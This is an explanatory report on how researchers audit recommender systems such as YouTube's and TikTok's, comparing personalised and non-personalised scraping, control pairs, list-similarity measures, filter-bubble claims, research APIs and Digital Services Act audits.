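# Personalised and non-personalised scraping in audits of recommender systems

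## How recommender systems personalise, and two ways to collect their output

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person to see. Such systems produce YouTube's homepage, TikTok's For You feed and X's default timeline. Personalisation is any change in their output that comes from what the platform knows or infers about the user. Researchers, journalists and regulators want to know how large that change is, and whether it leads some people towards false or harmful material.

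Most auditors have no access to a recommender system's software, so they collect its output from outside, in two main ways. In non-personalised scraping, a program collects the output with no user history, or as little as possible. In personalised scraping, the program uses accounts or browsers that the researchers have given a chosen history. The two methods suit different questions, and auditors have sometimes used one for a question suited to the other.

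### Candidates, ranking and signals

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), a guide to audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, describes three stages in selecting what a user sees. First, moderation blocks or demotes items that break the law or the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts a huge catalogue to a few hundred items, and ranking scores and sorts them.

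Several candidate generators run side by side. YouTube engineers quoted by Meßmer and Degeling describe one generator that finds videos on the same topic as the current video and another that finds videos people have often watched together with it. A third uses a model of the user's own viewing sequence. The ranking stage merges the candidates into one list. YouTube's homepage, search, autoplay, Shorts section and watch-next suggestions (those beside the current video) are separate products, each with its own team and objectives, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

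The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) describes the two basic ways to turn a viewing history into a prediction. Content-based filtering recommends items whose attributes resemble those of items the user already liked. Collaborative filtering finds other users with similar tastes and recommends what they liked. A common form of collaborative filtering, matrix factorisation, represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers. It predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying the user's list by the item's list, entry by entry, and adding up the products.

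Suppose each user and each film has only two numbers, one for action and one for comedy. The system scores a film for a user by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For a user with (0.9, 0.1), a film with (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. A film with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so it ranks lower. In practice, the system fits the numbers to past behaviour, and they may not match any genre a person could name.

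A new account with no history has no such numbers yet, so the system has to use other information, such as general popularity or the visitor's country. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and it also affects new items. According to Meßmer and Degeling, TikTok handles it by sending a new video to a small number of users and waiting for their reactions before distributing it more widely.

The signals that can enter these calculations are fairly well known:

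- past behaviour, both explicit (likes, blocks, follows) and implicit (how long a user watches, what the user skips);
- attributes that the user has declared or the platform has on file, such as age and gender;
- location and language;
- the device and its software;
- the time of the visit, since the stock of fresh items changes by the hour;
- the item now on screen.

Outsiders do not know how a platform weighs and combines the signals it uses to personalise recommendations. Meßmer and Degeling see a general shift, led by TikTok, from the "social graph" (whom a user follows) to the "interest graph" (what a user watches and for how long). This shift complicates auditing, because a platform may infer interests from a program that merely lets a video play to the end.

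### Context and personalisation

Watch-next suggestions show why a well-fitted recommendation is weak evidence of personalisation. Two of the YouTube generators described above need only the current video, so someone with no account and no cookies who opens a video about baking bread will get more videos about bread. The suggestions can look apt because they draw on other people's co-watching histories, but they are matched to the current video and use no information about the visitor.

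An auditor can measure personalisation by having two visitors with different histories open the same video at the same moment. One might have no history and the other five years of viewing. If their lists of suggestions differ by more than the lists of two identical visitors would, the excess is personalisation. Without this comparison, an auditor who clicks from suggestion to suggestion in an anonymous browser and ends up among conspiracy videos may have learned how the videos are linked but nothing about how YouTube treats individual users.

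Even without a login, a platform can infer a country from a browser's internet address, and the browser usually sends a preferred language too. Under the definition used here, changing recommendations based on either counts as personalisation, though a minimal form of it. Non-personalised scraping can therefore only minimise the user information available to the platform. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), a review of 176 audits of online platforms, recorded the country of an audit's internet addresses as part of the audit's geographical focus where that country might have affected the results.

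The best-known fear about personalisation is the "filter bubble", the supposed narrowing of what a user sees because a system adapts to that user. The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term around 2010 and popularised it with a 2011 book of that name. Meßmer and Degeling distinguish it from the "echo chamber", where the narrowing results from people's own preference for the like-minded. They point out that a researcher has to rule out that preference before attributing any effect to the algorithm.

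### Why auditors work from outputs

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as an empirical study that examines a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) took the idea from a type of field experiment that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a familiar later version, experimenters send employers equivalent CVs, some under the name Emily and some under the name Lakisha, and compare the replies. They infer discrimination from a difference in treatment between applicants who differ in one respect, without learning the employers' reasoning.

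Platforms treat their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers game the system. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would settle much anyway, since no ranking system contains a line telling it to discriminate by race, and its behaviour depends on both the code and the data it processes. They cite Reddit, which had published part of its ranking code. Expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did, and some resorted to feeding in data and watching the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that even a large platform's own engineers rarely understand how all the parts operate. According to Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, outsiders are left to study the outputs and, where possible, vary the inputs and see what changes.

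### The two designs on one platform

*Web Scraping for Research* (2024) defines scraping as automated data collection via the internet that captures data intended for a web page or app. This definition covers both personalised and non-personalised scraping, which differ in who the platform identifies the visitor as.

Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) describe two YouTube studies that illustrate this in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* To find out whether YouTube moderated comments differently under left-leaning and right-leaning videos, Jiang and colleagues scraped the comments and compared them, allowing for differences in engagement and hate speech. They did not need to imitate a viewer because their question concerned comments under public videos. An auditor of recommendations could work in much the same way, by opening each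 video on a fixed list in a clean browser, copying the watch-next suggestions, and clearing the browser before the next video. The results would show, for example, what share of the suggestions beside these videos led to conspiracy theories.

Hussein and colleagues asked how a user's watch history affects the number of misinformative videos that YouTube recommends. They set up automated accounts, had them watch popular videos with a particular stance on misinformation, and then collected and labelled the recommendations. They also varied age and gender, and kept the browser and cookie handling the same throughout. With this design, researchers can compare recommendations across watch histories, which they cannot do with a clean browser.

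A sock puppet is an account that imitates a user. Its weakness is that its behaviour is simulated. Bodo and colleagues warn that without a benchmark against real users, researchers can't tell whether an effect found with synthetic profiles exists outside the experiment. For their own project, they instead built a browser plug-in and planned to recruit 1,600 members of a Dutch survey panel to install it. This approach provided real user histories, but it also created serious privacy problems and gave them much less control over conditions.

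### Where the distinction came from

Sandvig and colleagues proposed five audit designs: code audits, user surveys, scraping, sock puppets, and crowdsourcing, in which hired people replace the sock puppets. They set scraping apart because researchers who scrape "are not acting like users". Their example is a journalist at *The Atlantic* who requested Netflix web addresses one after another and found 76,897 micro-genres of film. Such a scrape also involves no random assignment, so they thought it a poor basis for claims about causes.

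Sock puppets came closest to the classic audit, but Sandvig and colleagues expected the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make them unworkable in many important cases, and thought crowdsourcing more promising. They were too pessimistic about sock puppets. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, US court rulings later reduced the legal risk, although platforms can still forbid and block automated accounts.

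Bandy applied a revised list to 62 published audits, of which 25 concerned search and only eight concerned recommendation. Bandy renamed scraping "direct scrape" and dropped user surveys because they study people's experience rather than the system. Bandy also added the "carrier puppet", an impersonated user whose actions affect the real system and may also affect other people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, writing for regulators in the same year, restored surveys and separated scraping from collection through an API, the interface a platform provides for outside programs.

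| Method | Who lists it | Useful for, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | All three | Understanding what the designers intended and what the system optimises |
| User survey | Sandvig and colleagues, Ada Lovelace Institute | A rough picture of users' experience, as a lead for further work |
| Scraping | All three | Descriptive statements; comparing results for different groups or search terms |
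| API audit | Ada Lovelace Institute; the others count it as scraping | The same, with easier access |
| Sock puppet | All three | What a particular profile, or set of profiles, may experience |
| Carrier puppet | Bandy | No separate entry |
| Crowdsourced audit | All three | What real users see, and whether it differs between profiles |

Many scraping studies run without a login, or from a single account that may be the researcher's own. The Institute also calls it a "common confusion" to draw conclusions about personalisation from such data when the study made no attempt to model user behaviour. These studies can find a great deal of harmful material, but they cannot show that the platform directs it at particular people, because they only collect what the platform shows to one kind of visitor, or to no particular kind.

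The terms "non-personalized scrape" and "personalized scrape" come from Urman and colleagues, who used them to replace "direct scrape" and "sock puppet". Browser automation, software that operates a real web browser as a person would, had become common even in neutral data collection, so its use no longer distinguished the two designs. Urman and colleagues instead sorted studies by whether the researchers modelled users with specific characteristics. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) traces this change and notes that the two kinds of scraping were the most common audit methods under the new scheme. It keeps the older name, however, and describes a sock-puppet audit as scraping combined with controlled impersonation of users. The two vocabularies are compatible as long as readers don't assume that every automated browser is a sock puppet.

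Panigutti and colleagues classify audits by purpose, which may be to uncover an unknown risk, reverse-engineer a system, examine the design of an interface, or measure a known risk. They treat the method of data collection as a separate choice. They argue that the older lists suited a time when researchers had little access to platforms' data, whereas the Digital Services Act now gives vetted researchers a right to request some of it.

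Their examples support separating an audit's purpose from its method of collection. *Wall Street Journal* reporters used automated accounts on TikTok to expose a risk to children. Boeker and Urman used them to work out how language, location and engagement affect TikTok's For You feed, and Hussein and colleagues used them on YouTube to measure a known problem. Jiang and colleagues had the same purpose as Hussein and colleagues, but they scraped comments, a method that has almost nothing in common with using automated accounts.

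## What a personalisation effect is and how to measure it

An auditor who sees only a recommender system's output can treat the system as an unknown rule that assigns a probability to every item in the catalogue. The probabilities depend on a profile, meaning the history and attributes the platform can link to an account or browser, and on circumstances such as the time and the video on screen. Each list the auditor collects is one draw from those probabilities, so even two identical accounts may receive different lists.

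### Three quantities

Before comparing outputs, the auditor has to choose something to count, such as the share of partisan videos. Arguments about what "the algorithm" does to people often mix up three quantities:

- the neutral level, which is the share in the output for a visitor with no history;
- the profile contrast, which is the share for one history minus the share for another history (or for none);
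- the recommendation-versus-choice contrast, which is the share a user sees by following recommendations minus the share the same user would have chosen.

S(h) is the average share that the platform shows to an account with history h, and C(h) is the share on the path that the same user would choose. The neutral level is S(none), the profile contrast is S(a) − S(b), and the recommendation-versus-choice contrast is S(h) − C(h). An auditor who knows only S(none) can't work out either contrast, because both depend on how the platform responds to a history, and the second also depends on what the user wants.

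On an invented platform, partisan videos make up 2% of the output for a logged-out visitor, 20% for an account with a partisan user's history that follows the recommendations, and 40% on the path that user chooses. Personalisation adds 18 percentage points (20 − 2), yet the recommender shows this user 20 points less partisan content than the user would choose (20 − 40). A campaigner could correctly say that the platform shows ten times as much partisan content to people who already watch it, and the platform could correctly reply that its recommendations halve their intake.

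Two more invented platforms have the same neutral level but different contrasts:

| Platform | No history | Partisan history, following recommendations | Same user's own path | Profile contrast (points) | Recommendation versus choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 40% | +18 | −20 |
| B | 2% | 2% | 40% | 0 | −38 |
| C | 2% | 20% | 5% | +18 | +15 |

Platform B ignores the user's history. On platform C, the user watched some partisan videos out of curiosity and has little interest in more, so the platform recommends more of them than the user would choose. An auditor with a clean browser would find 2% on all three platforms. An auditor with sock puppets could tell B from the others, but would find the same 18-point difference on A and C, even though the two recommenders have opposite effects on how many partisan videos the user watches.

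*Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) reports an experiment from early 2022 in which automated browsers with no history visited YouTube. It counted a recommended video as "adult" if it was not available on YouTube Kids, the company's separate service for children. At the start, 93.7% of the homepage videos were adult in this sense. Browsers that then watched random videos from the homepage kept getting about the same mix. For browsers that watched videos from popular children's channels, the adult share fell to 41.5%, with most of the change in the first three videos. Preschool channels such as Little Baby Bum reduced the adult share most, while Ryan's World, which is for older children, brought in fewer preschool videos. All these browsers started from the same neutral level, so an auditor could not have used that level to predict how far each channel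 would move the recommendations.

A platform has a profile contrast for each pair of user histories, which is more than any auditor can measure. *Challenges in archiving the personalized web* (Le Merrer, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a site with 100 items. If the site's recommendations depend only on the item on screen, an auditor can collect them all in 100 visits. If they depend on the last two items, the auditor needs 10,000 visits, and if they depend on the last five, 10 billion. Auditors therefore have to pick a few histories, or vary a single attribute such as age, and their results apply to the profiles they picked.

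The recommendation-versus-choice contrast is harder to measure because nobody can observe the same user both with and without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual data are insufficient. Panel studies log what a group of real users clicked on, but not what the platform offered them. Audits with automated accounts record the offers, but they can't show what a comparable user would have watched otherwise. If an account follows recommendations and ends up with partisan videos, that is evidence against the recommender only if a similar user who ignored the recommendations would have watched fewer of them. The paper's "counterfactual bots" are designed to make that comparison, starting from real users' histories. Even a real history is an imperfect record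 of free choice, because earlier recommendations helped to produce it.

The same problem arises in online shopping. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. In a simple count of clicks, that page view is attributed to the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Estimates based on such counts attributed roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue to recommenders, which probably overstates their effect, possibly by a lot.

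### Noise and control pairs

Pariser's book on the filter bubble opens with two friends who searched for "BP" in spring 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. As Bruns (2019) recounts in *Filter bubble*, one friend got links about the spill, and the other got investment information and no news of the spill beyond an advertisement from BP. The friends were similar, and Pariser attributed the difference to personalisation. But one pair of searches is weak evidence of this, because two people with identical histories might also have received different results.

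Google's Danny Sullivan made a similar argument after DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, published a study blaming Google's personalisation for a filter bubble. He replied that search results involve very little personalisation and differ because of location, language, platform and time. Search Engine Land reported the exchange in *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating filter bubble*. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Sullivan did not count location and language as personalisation, whereas this report does. Differences caused by the time of a search are not personalisation under either definition, so an auditor has to remove them.

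The standard way to do so comes from a study of Google's search engine by Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2013), *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. They listed several reasons why the same query can produce different results:

- Google constantly updates its index of the web, so results change over time.
- Its data centres may hold slightly different versions of the index.
- It tailors results to the location that it infers from the internet address.
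- It runs A/B tests, in which it alters the results for some users to see whether they click more.
- An earlier search can influence the next one, which the study calls the carry-over effect.

A search can affect the results of the next one. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters", for example, got results about the shop in Hawaii as well as in Boston. To find out how long this effect lasts, the researchers ran pairs of queries in one browser, varying the wait between them, and ran only the second query of each pair in another browser. When "touring" came less than ten minutes after "test", the two browsers shared on average only seven of ten results, and some of the extra results were about Turing tests. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers waited 11 minutes between queries.

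Hannak and colleagues dealt with most other sources of noise by keeping conditions equal. All accounts ran the same query at the same moment, from neighbouring internet addresses, and through a single Google address so that they reached the same data centre. Some of these precautions came from earlier research on advertising, *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems* (Guha, Cheng and Francis, 2010). A/B tests remained a problem, because an outsider can't switch them off or see who is in them. In each experiment, they therefore ran two copies of one account, with the same settings and the same actions at the same time, so any difference between the copies' results had to be noise. The two copies are called a control pair, and only differences beyond those within the pair count as personalisation.

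To measure personalisation for real people, the researchers paid 200 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, two dollars each to run 80 Google searches while logged in. The searches passed through the researchers' server, which had two fresh accounts run each query at the same time. The workers' results differed from the fresh accounts' results more often than the fresh accounts' results differed from each other, by an average of 11.7% of results.

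This figure is a lower bound, because the workers' searches had to use an unencrypted version of Google that disabled some personalisation. Much of the difference came from location. Google gave workers the addresses of shops in their own areas, even though all the searches appeared to come from the same place. Results varied most between people for queries about companies and politics, such as "home depot" and "greece", and least for factual and medical queries, such as "what is gout".

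In separate experiments, the researchers looked for the causes of personalisation by comparing accounts that differed in one feature. To test gender, for instance, they created one male account, one female, one "other", and a second female account as the control. Each account ran 120 queries a day for a week. Only being logged in and the location of the internet address had a measurable effect. Age, gender, browser and operating system made no difference beyond the noise, and neither did a history of searches, clicks or visits to websites typical of a particular demographic group. In an extended version of the study, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) also found that 15.8% of results on Bing differed because of personalisation. They noticed no personalisation on DuckDuckGo, whose owners say that it does not personalise.

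Hannak and colleagues were surprised that history had no effect, and suggested that Google might use it only for the few minutes of carry-over. They warned that their method can detect personalisation but can't prove its absence, since an untested feature might matter. The result applies to Google Search in autumn 2012. In the experiment by Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, YouTube, which Google owns, changed its homepage after three children's videos.

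In the 2013 study, the researchers rented 22 machines in the same Amazon data centre in Virginia, but nine of them received results meant for Britain, probably because a database had the wrong location for their IP addresses. If the researchers had run one profile on those nine machines and another on the rest, they might have mistaken the database error for a large effect of the profile. Auditors can reduce this risk by assigning profiles to machines at random and swapping them between runs.

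In audits of recommender systems, noise can also grow during an experiment. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that two YouTube users with the same profile who watched the same videos in the same order would still get different recommendations, so they repeated their runs. If each account then clicks on its own top recommendation, the accounts' watch histories start to diverge. After twenty clicks, a chance difference at the start may look like an effect of the treatment. The auditor therefore needs several control pairs that follow the same clicking rule for the same number of steps.

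Whether carry-over is noise depends on the research question. The effect of the previous query is noise in a search audit of long-term profiles. But when an audit tests how quickly a video feed reacts to what someone has just watched, the effect of the previous video is the object of study, and researchers would miss it if they waited for it to fade.

### How to compare two lists

The Jaccard overlap is the simplest measure of how much two lists have in common. It is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one, and it runs from 0 for lists with no shared items to 1 for lists with the same items.

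Suppose an auditor collects 20 recommendations at the same time from each of two identical control accounts and one account with a profile. The control accounts share 16 items, so together they have 20 + 20 − 16 = 24 different items and an overlap of 16/24, or 0.67. The profiled account shares 10 items with a control account, so that pair has 30 different items and an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

An auditor without a control pair would attribute the whole difference of 0.67 (1 − 0.33) to the profile. But the identical accounts already differ by 0.33 (1 − 0.67), so only the excess of 0.33 counts as a personalisation effect. The profiled account lacks ten of the control account's 20 videos, and noise alone would account for four of those. The remaining six are 30% of the list, so an effect of 0.33 does not mean that personalisation replaced a third of the videos.

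With only one control pair, even the excess may be due to chance. If ten control pairs share from 14 to 18 items, their overlaps range from 0.54 to 0.82. A profiled account that shares 15 items with a control has an overlap of 0.60, which is within that range, so the auditor has no evidence of personalisation.

Jaccard overlap ignores the order of results, but order matters because people pay most attention to the top of a list. Hannak and colleagues found that logging in to Google changed the order of the results but not which results appeared. They detected this with edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one list into the other. Logged-in users' lists were about two edits away from those of users without cookies.

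Edit distance gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top. Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010), gives more weight to the top. It begins with the agreement at each depth: A₁ is the share of items in common when one looks only at the first item of each list, A₂ the share in common among the first two, and so on. It then takes a weighted average,

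RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …),

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights fall. With a small p, almost everything depends on the first few items.

With p = 0.9, rank-biased overlap gives a score of 0.90 to two lists that differ only in the order of their top two items, because they disagree only at depth one, which has a weight of 0.1. If items 19 and 20 change places instead, the score is 0.999. The Jaccard overlap of the first 20 items is 1 in both cases. Recommendation lists usually have only some items in common. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) points out that rank-biased overlap can compare such lists, while well-known measures such as Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlations can't. The auditor still has to subtract noise by comparing the score for profiled and control accounts with the score for pairs of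 control accounts.

None of these measures takes the content of the items into account. If two accounts get entirely different videos about the same speech from equally reliable broadcasters, their overlap is zero. Hannak and colleagues acknowledged this limit. An auditor who cares about partisanship or misinformation also has to label the items and compare the share of each kind between accounts, again with control pairs. If two identical accounts get 2% and 5% partisan videos, 6% on a profiled account does not show a personalisation effect.

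### The parts of the filter-bubble claim

Bruns's main objection to the filter bubble is that hardly anyone has defined it clearly. Pariser relied on anecdotes and gave no firm definition, so researchers had to write their own. One study may then report strong evidence of filter bubbles and another the opposite, although they measured different things. Bruns concludes that the idea has distracted researchers from the social causes of polarisation, and that it may be time to let the term fall out of use.

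The literature supports the complaint about definitions. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) lists several ways researchers have measured filter bubbles. One team simulated how far people's opinions lie from those of their contacts in a social network. Another calculated what share of a user's visits to news sites over four weeks went against that user's own leaning. A third averaged the political slant of the videos that YouTube recommended. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 40 empirical studies, some of which looked for the bubble in what a system recommends, some in what users do, and some in what users come to prefer.

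Bruns adds his own definition of a "filter bubble", a group of people who prefer to communicate with each other and exclude outsiders. This definition concerns whom people talk to, so nobody could test for such a bubble by collecting recommendations.

*What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* accepts that the original idea is ambiguous, but responds with a stricter definition instead of giving up the term. The paper, published in 2022, proposes a definition of the "technological" filter bubble that researchers can test. As *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) reports, such a bubble exists when the items recommended to someone become less varied as time passes, in whatever respect, because of choices by those who shape the recommendations. This can be measured, but it covers only one of the things that people fear. For the rest, it helps to split the popular claim into parts:

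| Claim | Comparison | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Users see different things | Output for different profiles at the same moment | Profiled accounts or real users, with control pairs |
| A user's feed narrows over time | Diversity of the same user's recommendations early and late | Repeated collection from the same accounts, and from controls over the same period |
| The feed is narrower than the user would choose | Recommendations against the user's own path | Real users' histories, and what the platform recommends to accounts with those histories |
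| The bubble is hard to leave | Output after a change of behaviour against output for an account that never had the old history | Accounts that switch from one kind of content to another |
| The feed changes attitudes | People's views with one feed against their views with another | Surveys of real people, ideally with feeds assigned at random |

Any of these claims can be true when the others are false. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) distinguishes diversity between users from diversity within one user's consumption. A platform that shows everyone the same football clips gives all its users the same narrow feed, while one that shows each person a different but broad selection makes feeds differ without making any of them narrow. An auditor who compares two profiles on a single day can't tell whether either feed has narrowed.

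To test for narrowing, the auditor needs a measure of diversity. A simple one is the chance that two items picked at random from a feed belong to the same topic, where a higher chance means less diversity. With four topics in equal shares, the chance is 0.25. If one topic grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, it rises to 0.52. The result depends on how finely the auditor divides the topics. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Sukiennik, Gao and Li, 2025) found that the filter bubble looked stronger when items were classified in more detail. The auditor also has to collect data from control accounts throughout the audit, because an election or a World Cup can narrow everybody's feed for a few weeks.

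Narrowing alone is not evidence that the recommender gives people less variety than they want. Someone who has just taken up chess may be glad to see little else, and might have searched for chess videos all evening even without recommendations. Testing this part of the claim requires comparing what the recommender shows people with what they would choose themselves. Accounts with an invented history can't provide that comparison, because they have no real user making choices.

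An auditor can test how hard a filter bubble is to leave by giving an account a history of one kind of content, switching it to another kind, and counting how many items it has to watch before its recommendations match those of an account without the old history. This measures how long the old behaviour keeps affecting the platform's recommendations, but it can't show whether a real person would make the switch.

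The evidence that Bruns cites against filter bubbles also covers only some of these claims. Three studies of Google's search engine and news service from 2018 found that users with different interests got largely the same results, or that personalisation had only minor effects on diversity. These studies provide little evidence about whether a video feed narrows over months. Bruns also cites survey research showing that people who come across news by accident on social media use more news sources than people who do not use social media. That is good evidence against the idea that platforms cut their users off from other media, but people can use varied media overall and still get a narrow feed on one platform.

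Scraping is least able to test claims about attitudes, because an automated account has no opinions to change. Stray and colleagues argue that measuring attitudes is essential, because a narrow feed that does not influence anyone is hardly a problem. They propose that researchers measure what people engage with, what the platform shows them and what they think, and test experimentally how each affects the next. They conclude from the existing evidence that each of these effects probably exists, but is often small and depends on the context. Their requirement is reasonable for claims about polarisation or radicalisation, but too strict for some other concerns, such as whether a platform shows children videos about self-harm, where a regulator may want to act on the exposure itself.

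## What collection without a user profile has shown

Auditors who collect without a user profile want to measure the neutral level, which is the output for a visitor with no history. No source provides exactly this, because each still reflects some information about the visitor or some filtering by the platform.

| Source | What the auditor collects | What remains in it |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browser | Recommendations for a visitor without an account | Location, language, device, and anything watched since the auditor last cleared the cookies |
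| Fresh account | Recommendations for a newly registered user | The same, plus age, gender and other registration details |
| Chronological feed | Posts from followed accounts, newest first | The user's choice of whom to follow |
| Feed without profiling | The alternative feed that EU law requires of very large platforms | Anything the platform does not treat as profiling, such as location |
| Data interface | Records of posts and accounts | The platform's rules about which records to release |

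Auditors usually use a logged-out browser for YouTube, where people can watch without an account. Some feeds, such as X's timeline, require a login, so auditors use a fresh account instead. In both cases, the recommendations don't stay neutral for long if the auditor keeps watching, as the experiment with children's channels on YouTube showed.

A chronological feed removes the platform's ranking but keeps the user's own choices. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, analysed the chronological and ranked feeds of 806 US Twitter users from February 2023. In a politically balanced subset, they measured how far users who saw the same accounts also shared a political side, on a scale from 0 (no sorting) to 1 (complete sorting). The chronological feed scored 0.15 and the ranked feed 0.06. They link this to other evidence that partisan sorting comes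 mostly from users' preferences. An auditor can use a chronological feed to isolate the effect of ranking, as later experiments on X do, but not to find out what a visitor with no history would see.

### Research interfaces

Platforms also release data through APIs, and most very large ones use a research API to give vetted researchers the access that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. API queries involve no user profile, but they return posts and accounts rather than the recommendations a user would see. YouTube's API once had functions, since removed, that made recommendation audits easy. According to Efstratiou and colleagues, this is the main reason so many audits studied YouTube.

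Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much of what users see is available through the platforms' research APIs. They ran one sock puppet on Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, before the US presidential election, and one on TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Both accounts interacted mainly with political posts, and together they collected more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours of scrolling. The researchers found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts in the APIs.

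The gaps have different causes. For much of the study period, Instagram's owner, Meta, gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49.35% of the collected posts came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. The current rule would exclude only 2.47% of the same posts, so the 50% figure is out of date, although posts can still be missing for other reasons.

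TikTok has no follower threshold, but posts that disappear from the platform also disappear from its API. By 4 March 2025, 23.3% of the collected TikTok posts were no longer online. That is close to the 25% missing from the API, so removal probably explains most of the gap, though Bekavac and Mayer say they can't attribute exact losses to single causes. Political posts disappeared more often. At the last check, 53.57% of them were still online, compared with 79.15% of other posts. If 30% of the posts that users saw were political, an auditor collecting posts after such losses would find that only about 22% of the remaining posts were political.

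The APIs also leave out much of the information that comes with a post. TikTok's had 17% of the data fields that a browser receives, and Meta's had 42%. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record content warnings, fact-checks or reduced distribution, so researchers can't see whether the platform intervened. The APIs leave out stories and live streams altogether.

These percentages come from two political feeds during election campaigns, when platforms often moderate more heavily, and they may differ for other topics.

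### The feed without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as interests or behaviour. The option is meant for users, but it could also give auditors a convenient neutral source if the profiling really stops.

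The Act also requires yearly independent audits of these platforms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how auditors checked the option in the first round:

- YouTube's auditor inspected the code and compared results before and after switching off the profiling settings.
- The auditors of Pinterest and Snap inspected code and documentation.
- Facebook's auditor questioned managers and checked that the option existed.
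- TikTok's auditor assessed the design and implementation of the option, and noted that it uses location.
- X's auditor cut back its planned tests because the necessary experts were not available.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It concluded that auditors could confirm that a non-profiling option exists, but not that it eliminates profiling. A platform might use less data about a user and still target the same behaviour by other means. The auditors also used methods from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but recommender systems change constantly.

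KPMG, TikTok's auditor, admitted this difficulty. The Act also requires platforms to let users modify their recommendations, and KPMG could not establish that TikTok's options for this had worked throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the system. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG acknowledged such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. They read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

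Outside auditors could use sock puppets, as Solarova and colleagues recommend, to test the option of a feed without profiling. They would give the accounts different histories, switch them all to that feed, and check whether their recommendations still differed by more than those of control pairs. TikTok's version would still be slightly personalised under the definition used here, because it depends on location.

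### Crawling YouTube's recommendations

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) names Zeynep Tufekci among the first to argue, in 2018, that YouTube recommends increasingly extreme videos to keep people engaged. Several teams tested this idea with crawls, in which a program opens many pages without logging in and records the recommendations on each. A crawl can show what YouTube recommends to a newcomer and how its recommendations link one video or channel to another. Researchers can also compare dates, places or topics by repeating the crawl with the other conditions unchanged. But they can't use such crawls to study how YouTube treats different users or adapts to them.

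Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues sorted 281 channels into three groups in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019). The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. "Alt-lite" channels flirted with white-supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and "Alt-right" channels promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers added 68 media channels for comparison.

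Between May and July 2019, a program collected 2,474,044 video recommendations and 14,283 channel recommendations from YouTube without logging in. The channel recommendations came from channels' own pages. The program visited channels in random order so that earlier visits would not bias the results, and it connected through seven locations in the US, Canada, Switzerland and Brazil.

The study then simulated a viewer who starts at a channel in one group and follows five recommendations, chosen at random but weighted towards the more frequent ones. Through channel recommendations, a viewer who started in the Intellectual Dark Web had about a 25% chance of reaching an Alt-lite channel, and one who started in the Alt-lite had about a 4% chance of reaching an Alt-right channel. Through video recommendations, the chance of getting from the Alt-lite to the Alt-right was about 0.05%. Even this is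 probably too high, because the simulation ignored video recommendations that led outside the sample, which were more than three quarters of the total.

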